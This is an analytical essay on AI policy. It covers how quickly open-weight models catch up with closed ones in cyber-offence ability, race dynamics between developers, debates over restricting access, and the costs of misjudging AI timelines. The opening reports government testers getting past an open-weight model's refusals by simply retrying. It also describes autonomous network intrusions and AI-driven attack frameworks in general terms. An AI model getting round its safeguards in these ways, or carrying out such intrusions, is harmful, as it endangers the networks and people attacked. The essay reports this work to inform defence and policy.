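On this reasoning, defenders had less time in 2026, when AISI put the cyber lag at four to seven months, than in 2025, when it was six to ten. The safeguards on open-weight models barely slowed AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. A full attempt on AISI's simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude. DeepSeek's model got less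 far on average, but an attacker needs only one attempt to succeed.

The abilities open-weight models stand to gain next are more dangerous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their safeguards switched off, broke into a well-secured simulated company network without human help in every completed run.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called this kind of window an "adaptation buffer". She was replying to people who want to indefinitely stop dangerous models from spreading, and who she thinks confuse two kinds of policy target. One is the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems of the day, which always take enormous resources to build. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice engineer smallpox, which gets cheaper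 to build every year once somebody has achieved it.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium each year. At first inspectors could watch the large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, a task that requires a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. An indefinite ban would therefore become more invasive and less effective over time, and Toner would rather delay the spread a little and use that time to prepare.

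Toner's buffer can begin earlier than AISI's preparation time, because it starts when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability, which may be before any model has it. Governments and companies can therefore lengthen it by forecasting better or by holding back wide release. Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. She suggests using the time, for example, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop broad-spectrum antivirals and help the operators of critical infrastructure rework their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more work of this kind as a complement to controlling what AI systems can do.

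How much the lag matters depends on how long a defence takes to build. A company can often patch its software within weeks, so a few months' warning is valuable. Vaccine factories take years to build, so work on them has to start long before a closed model has the dangerous ability. It then makes little difference whether open-weight models follow four or seven months later. For biological threats, better forecasting could add far more time to prepare than any likely change in the lag.

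Forecasts have been poor, at least in cyber security. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, on a network that AISI had spent five months building and that OpenAI's models had just broken into: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." If people who test these models for a living are surprised, most organisations cannot count on forecasts to give them time to prepare.

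### Why the lag is a poor guide to the window

The length of the window depends on the catch-up time, or how long followers will need to reach today's frontier. The measured lag is only how long they took to reach an older level. In May 2024, an open-weight model matched GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Anyone who assumed the same lag would have expected Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, to stay ahead until the second half of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Llama 3.1 matched it in July 2024, about a month after Sonnet's release.

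The lag can also make the window look too short. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 150 on a capability index, the best closed one scores 158, and both sides gain 14 points a year. The lag and the catch-up time are then both about seven months. A closed developer then releases a model that scores 165. The next day, the lag is still about seven months, because the date when the frontier passed 150 hasn't changed. But open-weight models now have 15 points to gain, which would take them almost 13 months.

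Claude Mythos Preview made a big jump of this kind in cyber abilities in April. If Nathan Lambert is right that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had matched it by the end of October, catching up took a little under seven months, and the top of AISI's range would have been a good forecast. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by October, so with the same delay an open-weight model would match its abilities by about May 2027, though one earlier case is weak evidence for such a date.

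Windows of equal length can also contain very different amounts of progress, because the frontier now rises more than twice as fast as it did before reasoning models. Defenders don't automatically speed up with it, since they still have to test patches, replace old equipment and train staff. If a new method of attack appears every six months and open-weight models can carry it out six months later, defenders can prepare for one at a time. If a new method appears every two months, they have to prepare for three at once, even though they still have six months for each. Toner is pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive together within a few years.

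A fast-moving frontier also helps defenders, because those with access to the best closed model are further ahead of attackers who rely on open-weight ones. Some people told Toner that this solves the problem, since a newer model could always defend against an older one. She thinks it will work to some extent in some cases. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre is more doubtful. Its *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. An attacker whose AI agent makes a mistake can start again, but a hospital that lets an agent reconfigure its network may not get a second chance.

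### What attackers have done so far

On 24 November 2026, three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). They attributed many of these attacks to "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let an AI model plan and carry out an attack step by step. Developers built these frameworks for red teaming, in which security staff attack their own organisation to find its weaknesses.

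*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials found the frameworks work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they saw no new kinds of weakness and no abilities beyond those a typical attacker could already get. They concluded that ordinary good security practice would stop "nearly everything" they had seen. The attacks are also noisy, which makes them easy to detect, although later frameworks may be stealthier.

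The narrowing gap has probably caused little of the damage so far, because attackers who can succeed with old models do not need the lag to fall from seven months to four. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike, who says that many attackers are getting good results from older open-weight models. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave the model only rudimentary instructions. Within 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited an SQL injection flaw, a well-known mistake that lets an outsider send commands to a website's database.

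Loui's example also shows that a window can close without a new model, because improved software around an old model can make it better at hacking even though its weights never change. Toner raised this possibility in 2025. The NCSC also found that some attackers buy access to models from illegal resellers, so they don't have to wait for the window to close. The developer of a closed model can cut off those accounts, but only after noticing them.

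AISI's argument assumes that defenders will use the time they get, as software makers often do. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But many of the organisations that run the software do not use the time they get. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, blamed the danger on weaknesses that organisations had "tolerated for far too long". Three more months will not necessarily lead an organisation to fix a known flaw it has ignored for years.

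The NCSC's reassurance about ordinary security practice applies to the attacks of autumn 2026, which mostly used cheap models. It may not hold once attackers have something like GPT-6 Astra. The simulated network that GPT-6 Astra broke into followed many of the recommended practices, and the NCSC had reviewed its design. Nobody was defending the network in real time, so nobody could notice the noise that gives away many current attacks. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that good basic security will be enough in 2027. The NCSC's own tone changed within about a week, and its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress at the frontier "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

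### A model of the race

A close rival may tempt the leading developer to cut its safety work short. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this with a simple mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of teams |
| c | A team's capability, which the model draws at random between 0 and µ |
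| µ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |
| s | A team's safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster) |
| Δ | The leader's margin in capability over the second team |

Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if a disaster occurs. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

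The leader's margin matters when every team knows every other team's capability. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s. The second team is Δ behind, so it can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which would give it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), because the leader's AI succeeds with probability s. The second team therefore has no reason to take the risk as long as

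s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or equivalently s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ / e, or complete safety if its margin is at least as large as the enmity. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

| Leader's margin (Δ) | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The most capable team always wins this version of the race, just as it would if every team took full precautions. The only effect of the competition is to make the winner less careful.

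### When a close rival does not raise the danger

The margin has no effect if the teams don't know it. Suppose no team knows even its own capability. If one of them cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when

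s = µ / (e × n)

and a team takes full precautions if this comes to 1 or more. If each team knows only its own capability, the formula becomes s = c / (en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Neither formula contains Δ, so a leader with a rival right behind it is exactly as careful as one that is far ahead.

Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

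| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every column of the table, risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Public rankings of AI developers therefore add to the risk in this model, compared with such ignorance, because they show each company how close its rivals are. However, in some cases with low enmity, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can undermine trust and make agreements harder to reach. Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses with this kind of agreement in mind, since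 companies cannot hold each other to a shared pace without measuring it.

Low enmity between teams also makes a close race safer. If the second team would be nearly as happy with the leader's success as with its own, it has little reason to take risks to win. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams.

The model does not measure the margin in months, but it can be converted. If full precautions would delay a team by T months, a lead of L months corresponds to a margin of L / T, and the leader can take full precautions as long as L is at least e × T. With a three-month lead and the most hostile rival possible, a company could complete two months of testing. If full safety took 12 months, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 25%, and a one-month lead would allow 8%. So whether a shorter lead matters depends on how long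 the safety work takes. Tests and filters may take weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a system far more capable than people reliably safe.

The formula depends only on the gap between the first and second teams. If OpenAI is one month behind Anthropic, the formula gives the same level of danger whether Moonshot is eight months behind or five. More teams raise the danger on average, but only because the top two are then likely to be closer together. The narrowing gap between open-weight and closed models is therefore weak evidence of a more dangerous race, since the leading American companies were already much closer to one another.

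This could change if some rivals are more hostile than others, a possibility Armstrong and colleagues leave out for simplicity. The leader would then have to satisfy s ≤ Δ / e for each rival separately. If full safety again takes 12 months, a friendly rival one month behind, with an enmity of 0.2, would limit the leader to a safety level of 42%, while a bitter rival four months behind, with an enmity of 1, would limit it to 33%. If American companies and officials see China as a bitter rival, its progress could make the race more dangerous even while China remains in third or fourth place.

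The race model also has only one finish line, while real companies release a new model every few months and can learn from small accidents. It assumes that safety always slows a company down relative to its rivals, but customers may prefer a reliable product, and a law can impose the same precautions on everyone. Anthropic waited two months before giving the general public a model as strong as Mythos Preview, even though OpenAI had a strong competitor out within weeks, which is some evidence against the race model. Anthropic lost sales but probably little of its research lead, because its own staff could use the model throughout, so the delay was an easier test than a pause in development would have been.

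### Few actors or many

Clark worries more about control than about any single kind of attack. He writes that most AI policy ideas assume that a few companies make the models and that the public can use them only through those companies. A government can then require the companies to check who their customers are or to filter dangerous requests. If anyone can download a model nearly as good, these rules cover only part of what people use.

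A proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, shows the difficulty. As Clark describes it, an American standards body would test leading models for dangers to national security. Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and the law could later require it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all take part, but Moonshot would not have to. If an American company added a filter because of the tests, the filter would protect the public only until an open-weight model had the same ability. The tests would still be useful, because defenders would learn from them what to expect.

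Clark also expects wide access to do a great deal of good, by helping people start businesses and by giving anyone who can run a model an independent supply of AI. AISI adds that users of open-weight models can keep their data private, and that no provider can alter or withdraw a model they depend on. It also notes that some safety research, including its own, requires access to the weights.

Wide access should also make it harder for one company to dominate. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *The AI Market Will Not Belong to Five Models*, argues that open-weight models can do this without beating the leading ones, as long as they give customers "a credible right to exit", which limits what the leading companies can charge and the terms they can impose. By this argument, an open-weight model six months behind is nearly as useful as one three months behind, because most customers can manage with a slightly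 older model.

Ramakrishnan's argument concerns markets, and it is much weaker when applied to a company or government that wants to use AI to gain political or military power. Such an actor may have no customers to lose. To counter it, rivals would need similar abilities at the same time and enough chips to use them on a large scale, and downloading a model doesn't provide the chips. If AI is speeding up AI research, the leader could also gain a great deal during a lag of a few months. A short lag therefore protects fairly well against high prices but may not protect against a takeover.

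Competition between closed developers can also prevent dominance, without giving criminals the weights. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already check one another. But all three are American, and their rivalry does not protect foreign customers from the American government. In the early summer of 2026, that government restricted Anthropic's latest models through export controls, then lifted them. On 5 July, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) concluded that access to the best American models seemed to depend on who was "on top in the White House this week". For people outside the United States, an open-weight model that is some months behind may be safer to rely on than a better one they could lose access to.

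The claim that wide access makes everyone safer by helping defenders has less support, at least for now. David Chismon, one of the officials behind the NCSC's November statement, had recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. The long run may be different. Johnson reports that Rob Joyce, a former head of cyber security at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire, which does widespread damage but also clears the brush that makes such fires dangerous. Organisations that replace their neglected systems, before or after an attack, may end up harder to attack. That hope is plausible for software, which its owners can repair, but it is harder to see an equivalent for a pandemic.

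### The dispute over restricting access

Restrictions on new closed models keep most people from using the most capable models for a while, whereas bans on open-weight models are meant to stop others from catching up. Many people don't distinguish between these policies when they argue that a short lag makes restrictions pointless because whatever a government keeps from the public will soon be available anyway.

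A restriction on a new closed model does its work only until an open-weight model matches it. But most of its costs end then too. Let W be the window in months, h the harm that the restriction prevents each month, k what it costs legitimate users each month, and F the fixed cost of setting it up. The net benefit is

(h − k) × W − F

If h is smaller than k, the restriction is a mistake however long the window is. If h is larger, a shorter window reduces the benefit, but the policy is a mistake only if the fixed cost F exceeds that benefit. With h = 10, k = 6 and F = 20, for example, a 12-month window gives a net benefit of 28 and a four-month window gives a net loss of 4. With F = 2, the four-month window gives a net benefit of 14. A short lag is therefore a good argument against an elaborate licensing system but a poor one against a company giving defenders its new model a few weeks before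 everyone else.

Restrictions can also change W. Holding a model back may slow followers by preventing distillation. But Evans (2026) asked on 28 June how anyone could build a company around a model that "could be turned off tomorrow", and expected more people to turn to open-source models as a result. More customers would bring the followers more money and experience. Evans still thought it reasonable for the government to do something about the cyber threat, but called the way it had done so a mess.

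The case against banning open-weight models is stronger. MINT Research (2026) summarises an argument by Lambert that a ban by the United States alone would cut Americans off from researchers elsewhere without stopping criminals from getting the models, which would remain legal in China. Lambert would prefer an American company to release a comparable open-weight model. A commentary in Semafor also calls enforcing a ban futile and recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model without safeguards.

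Some of the opposition to a ban comes from companies with something to gain. In July, Nvidia, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and others published an open letter about open source. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the sentiment was genuine. Nvidia, at least, has a commercial reason to oppose a ban, because people need chips to run open-weight models. Lambert's argument does not depend on the companies' motives.

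An international ban would avoid Lambert's objection but would be extremely hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because the weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Model weights, however, are files that people can copy, and the hardware needed for a given ability keeps getting cheaper.

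Toner accepts most of this but still supports short delays. She thinks it is valuable that developers keep new frontier models private while open equivalents come out months or years later. A three-month delay would extend a four-month window to seven months and a 12-month window to 15. If defenders need six months to repair their systems, the delay matters far more in the first case, because four months is too short and 12 is already enough. A brief delay may therefore be worth more when the lag is shorter, if the developers of the best open-weight models agree to it. Most of them are in China, so an American or British rule could not secure the delay without Chinese cooperation.

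Restrictions on chips avoid part of this problem because they apply to the frontier. Toner notes that export controls cannot stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Such a limit would not affect models whose weights are already public, though it might slow the next generation of followers. It would also leave fewer developers at the frontier, which is an advantage to someone who fears a race but a drawback to someone who fears that one developer will win it.

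## What it costs to expect advanced AI too early or too late

People who misread the gap between AI systems may expect advanced AI too early or too late, but the mistake does harm only through what it leads them to do. If someone who expects it in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2045 keep the same jobs, save the same amounts and vote for the same candidates, neither loses anything by being wrong.

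The cost of a mistaken timeline is the difference between how things turn out and how they would have turned out if the person had acted on the right date. Let V(a, t) be the value of the outcome when someone takes action a and advanced AI arrives at date t. If A is the action they took and B is the best action for the true date, then

cost = V(B, t) − V(A, t)

Someone who has the right date and uses it well bears no cost in this sense, even if AI does terrible damage, because a better date would not have helped. A cost also doesn't prove that anyone chose badly. A family that insures its house and never has a fire has lost the premiums, but it was probably right to pay them.

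The table gives examples. "Soon" means by the end of 2030. Even people who predict the date correctly give something up to act on their prediction, so the first and last rows list losses they had good reason to accept.

| Expected | Arrives | Government | Research funder | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soon | Soon | Hasty laws and neglect of other business | Cancelled ten-year projects, which would have finished too late | An unfinished degree, which would have had little time to pay off |
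| Soon | Late | Years of strict rules that prevent no disaster, and less trust in the next warning | No new research fields and few trained researchers, because the money went to two-year projects | A missing degree and a thin pension |
| Late | Soon | No experts, testing facilities or legal powers, so only blunt emergency measures remain | Half-finished programmes and money still in the bank | Years of training for work that AI now does |
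| Late | Late | The pay of a small expert staff with little to do yet | Few results for years while new fields grow | A lower income while studying and saving |

### The case that being late is worse

If advanced AI takes a government by surprise, the harm may be irreparable, whereas a government that prepares unnecessarily mostly wastes money. Winter and Bullock (2026) base a policy on this argument in *Radical Optionality*. They think there is a real chance that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution will arrive within ten years. To govern it, a government would need specialists, secure testing facilities and flexible legal powers, which take years to put in place. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond in a measured way.

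They therefore want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but to spend almost without limit on expertise, information and legal powers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 456*, presented this as a third way between regulating and not regulating. Winter and Bullock would support such spending even with a 95% chance of wasting the money, because the other 5% would justify it "a thousand times over". For that, a successful programme must be worth 20,000 times its cost, since 5% of 20,000 is 1,000. A $1 billion programme would have to do $20 trillion worth of good, somewhat less than the American economy produces in a year. That is conceivable if the programme determines whether the transition goes well or badly, but few programmes do. To break even, a successful programme would have to be worth only 20 times its cost.

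The argument depends on preparation taking longer than the warning period. Governments and experts tend to notice fast growth late. Winter and Bullock give the example of the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade kept predicting that solar power would level off or decline while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year, or about ninefold in ten years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further and says there is a strong chance that nobody will know when such AI will arrive until it is too late for the world to act.

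Some preparation is quick, however. The short-lived export controls on Anthropic's models in the summer of 2026 showed that the American government can act fast, though Benedict Evans called its handling of them a mess. This fits the philosopher Toby Ord's argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that a government that waits for certainty is in effect choosing one of the bluntest and least effective responses. Ord also warns governments against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they prefer. That would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

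The argument that expecting advanced AI too late is far worse than expecting it too early also assumes that the harm from being unprepared is irreversible, which is true of only some harms. Nobody can undo human extinction or recall model weights that others have downloaded. But computer security recovered from a bad start. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that when the first internet worms spread, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders caught up through safer browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. The damage ran to billions of dollars but did not last. The argument therefore depends on how likely the worst outcomes are, and someone can believe that advanced AI is coming soon without thinking those outcomes are likely.

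Preparation must also help, or at least do no harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* objects that nobody knows whether many AI policies would help or harm. For example, limiting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate the market and make many products depend on one model, so attackers could exploit the same flaws in all of them. If a measure is as likely to cause a disaster as to prevent one of the same size, its expected benefit is zero, however large the disaster. Winter and Bullock accept that policies can backfire, so they prefer hiring experts to restricting companies.

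Their willingness to spend almost unlimited political effort is harder to accept, because officials have so little of it. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 410*, imagines a senior policymaker already dealing with a land war, inflation and terrorist plots when a worried researcher says that something like a god will arrive in two years. The policymaker's staff must take time to learn about AI from other work, such as helping constituents with medical problems. Companies will send more people to any negotiation and will know more about the technology. If a new law passes, opponents will attack it for years. If the policy works, it will prevent a disaster that most people had never heard of, so even the policymaker may never know whether it was worth the trouble.

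### What a false alarm costs

The weakest premise is that a government can undo preparation it turns out not to need. It can stop spending, but rules are harder to remove, and Winter and Bullock themselves say regulation is more persistent than people expect. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law about home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. Their other example is nuclear power, which they think excessive regulation made uncompetitive. They think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution as a result, which would mean that excessive caution can also do irreversible harm.

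Governments sometimes reverse their policies. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But the Knight First Amendment Institute also describes a new power that lasted. Terrorist attacks with dynamite, then a new invention, helped bring about the FBI's growing surveillance, which the country came to accept.

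A policy can also help if AI arrives soon and do harm if it arrives late. American controls on chip exports to China slow Chinese companies now, but they also encourage China to build its own chip industry. Ord warns that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips, and adds that the officials who drafted the controls knew of this danger but were thinking about shorter timelines.

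Forecasters can lose credibility when a prediction fails, and this has already happened to some extent with the scenario *AI 2027*. After Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, moved the expected date later, Gary Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the United States was rebuilding its economy "around a myth". By Marcus's account, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled.

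AI 2027 offered its year as an illustration, but many newspapers reported it as a firm prediction. In a forecast that Forethought reproduces, Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything by 2028. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. This forecast predates his group's November update. Suppose a sceptic gave a 5% chance by 2028. If no such AI arrives by then, the sceptic will have given that outcome a probability of 95% and Kokotajlo 73%, a likelihood ratio of 1.3. This is weak evidence that the sceptic understands AI better. Ord says most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining", so the public is unlikely to see it that way.

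*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people who focus on AI doom seriously reconsider if 2028 feels much like 2025, when it was written. Agreeing on a test in advance is better than arguing about it afterward, though someone with Kokotajlo's forecast should change their mind only modestly after a quiet 2028. Announcing too early that a prediction has failed is also risky. Marcus wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not come in President Trump's second term, which lasts until January 2029. But Kokotajlo's group sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026, so an official who had stopped preparing when the scenario's date moved later would have had reason to start again.

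Expecting AI soon also discourages slow work, and people rarely notice the loss because the work never appears. Ord nearly did not write *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival, for fear that AGI was too close, and has since met many people who took up work on those threats after reading it. Giving What We Can, a charity that Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate more, now has over 10,000 members. Ord estimates that a new book takes about five years to have an effect and puts the chance of transformative AI in that time at about one in five, which leaves about an 80% chance that the book would be in time. These examples make slow work look better than it is, since people seldom write essays about their books that changed nothing. Even so, a 20% chance that AI comes first is too small to rule out a project that would otherwise be clearly worth doing.

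Retirement savings are the clearest case of a personal cost. Elon Musk has predicted that in a decade or two AI will create such abundance that nobody will need to save for retirement. Schrager (2026) is also optimistic about AI but replies in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement* that it cannot suspend the basic laws of economics. Suppose a 35-year-old believes Musk, stops saving $5,000 a year and starts again at 45. With returns of 5% a year above inflation, the missing savings would have grown to about $167,000 by age 65. If Musk is right, someone who kept saving has only postponed $50,000 of spending to a time when money matters less.

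For an individual, expecting advanced AI too early can be worse than expecting it too late, contrary to the usual claim. A government's preparations might prevent a disaster, but a person can't prevent one by neglecting their pension. Career choices are less clear-cut, because a researcher who joins an important project too late may lose a chance to influence it.

Finally, believing that advanced AI is near may encourage companies to race. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that the people who feared smarter-than-human machines have so far only accelerated their development. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, adds that such warnings gave AI companies far more power than they deserve and eventually led the government to try to seize the technology. In a LessWrong discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one commenter expects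 work aimed at short timelines to do little harm if AI comes late. Another disagrees, because companies such as Anthropic seem to reason that AI could come soon and that they should therefore be at the frontier to make it safe, and they then push the frontier forward.

It is hard to tell how much of the race to blame on these beliefs, since companies and governments also had commercial and military reasons to want better AI. But if the accusation is right, the cost formula misses part of the harm. It treats the arrival date as fixed, when a prediction that attracts enough money can bring that date forward. The prediction would then turn out to be right, and the formula would show no error.

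### Clark's two kinds of measure

In *Import AI 405*, Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, asked which policies he would regret supporting if powerful AI came later than he expected. In March 2025, he believed it would probably arrive during the presidential term then under way. Until then he had recommended only "no regret" measures, which would be useful whether it arrived in 2030 or 2040. He had called for outside testing of AI models, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, more investment in chip factories and power stations, and better security at leading AI companies.

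Clark then asked whether these would be enough if powerful AI came in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". The more extreme measures that might help have costs that he would regret if it came late:

| Measure | Benefit if AI comes soon | Cost if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme security at AI companies | Less chance of hacking or theft by insiders | Slower progress and unhappy staff, and companies may later abandon the security |
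| Compulsory outside testing before release | Testers may find dangers before the public gets the model | Slower development, and a backlash like the one against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill |
| Dramatic public demonstrations of misuse | Politicians pay attention | People ignore later warnings |

The demonstrations carry a further risk on any date, since they might give someone the idea.

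Security appears on both of Clark's lists, so the lists differ partly in degree. Locking the server room is sensible on any timeline, but searching every employee each evening makes sense only if the threat is near. Compulsory testing would also do some good if powerful AI came late, because weaker models can be dangerous too. Clark may have given more weight to the burden of testing than an outsider would, since some of it would fall on Anthropic.

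A third kind of measure, which Clark does not list, is useful only if AI comes late. It includes much of the slow work that Ord describes, such as founding a research field or rising through a government department. A government or funder that considered only Clark's two kinds would tend to neglect this work.

People with very different views of AI can often agree on no-regret measures. *AI as Normal Technology* uses the same term for whistleblower protection, incident reporting and more technical expertise in government, although its view of AI is much less alarming than Clark's. But a measure that is useful whenever advanced AI arrives may still be hard to carry out. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, selected 20 policies that should perform well in five futures, ranging from a plateau in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. One of the most urgent, a unified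 EU capital market, also received the lowest rating for political feasibility and the highest for difficulty. A government can also regret funding such a measure if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

### Where the better choice flips

A simple calculation shows how likely early arrival must be before a government should adopt the strict measures that Clark might regret. The numbers are invented and could be in billions of dollars. Strict measures cost 10 no matter when AI arrives. If AI arrives early and the government has waited, the damage is 100, half of which strict measures would have prevented. If AI arrives late, the government can prepare later, and the calculation ignores that cost.

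| Choice | Loss if AI arrives soon | Loss if AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| Strict measures now | 10 + 50 = 60 | 10 |
| Wait | 100 | 0 |

Waiting is therefore a mistake that costs 40 if AI arrives soon, and acting is a mistake that costs 10 if it arrives late. If p is the probability that AI arrives soon, the expected losses are

strict measures: 60p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 50p

waiting: 100p

These are equal when p is 20%. Above that, strict measures are better, so a government can reasonably adopt them while believing that AI will probably come late. More generally,

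threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of being caught out)

which here is 10 / (10 + 40). Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years happens to fall exactly on this threshold.

Changing the two least certain numbers moves the threshold a great deal:

| Damage if unprepared | Share that strict measures prevent | Strict measures are better if p is above |
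|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 15% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% |
| 100 | 15% | 67% |
| 100 | 5% | Never better |

People can therefore agree on when advanced AI will arrive and still disagree about policy, or agree about policy despite expecting very different dates. Someone who expects damage of 1,000 and thinks the measures would work should act on a 5% chance of early arrival, while someone who thinks the measures would barely work should oppose them even if advanced AI is certain to arrive next year.

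Lost credibility raises the threshold. Suppose a false alarm creates a 20% chance that the government ignores the next warning, which is real, and loses 40 as a result. The expected loss from a false alarm then rises by 8, from 10 to 18, and the threshold rises from 20% to 18 / 58, or 31%.

No-regret measures also raise the probability of early arrival that the government needs to justify the strict package. Suppose these measures break even if AI comes late and cut the loss from 100 to 80 if it comes soon. They are then never worse than waiting, so the government only has to decide whether to go further. If the strict package includes them, its expected loss is 10 + 50p, where p is the probability of early arrival. The expected loss with the no-regret measures alone is 80p, so the strict package is better only when p is above about 33%.

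*AI as Normal Technology* rejects this kind of calculation for AI policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of earlier ones, but nobody has comparable data or a precise model for AI disasters, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The objection is weaker against a threshold, because the government need only decide whether the probability is above or below 20%. But the threshold itself depends on estimates of the damage and of the share that strict measures would prevent, and the objection applies fully to both.

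### Whether sharper forecasts are worth buying

If a perfect forecast told the government when AI would arrive, it could avoid both mistakes. The forecast is worth the expected cost of mistakes without it, which is the smaller of 40p and 10(1 − p):

| Probability that AI arrives soon | Best choice without a forecast | Value of a perfect forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait | 0.8 |
| 20% | Either | 8 |
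| 50% | Strict measures | 5 |
| 90% | Strict measures | 1 |

The forecast is most useful at the threshold, where the government can't tell which choice is better, and of little use when the government is already fairly sure. A forecast that can't change the decision is of no use. With a threshold of 20%, for example, raising the estimate from 50% to 60% would make no difference.

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think people spend far too much time on timelines. They want a pause whether advanced AI is two years away or fifteen, and they have seen people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones that turn out worse. Responding to mass unemployment would require much the same laws whether the jobs disappeared in five years or seven. Another forecast has no practical value to people who would make the same choice for any plausible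 date.

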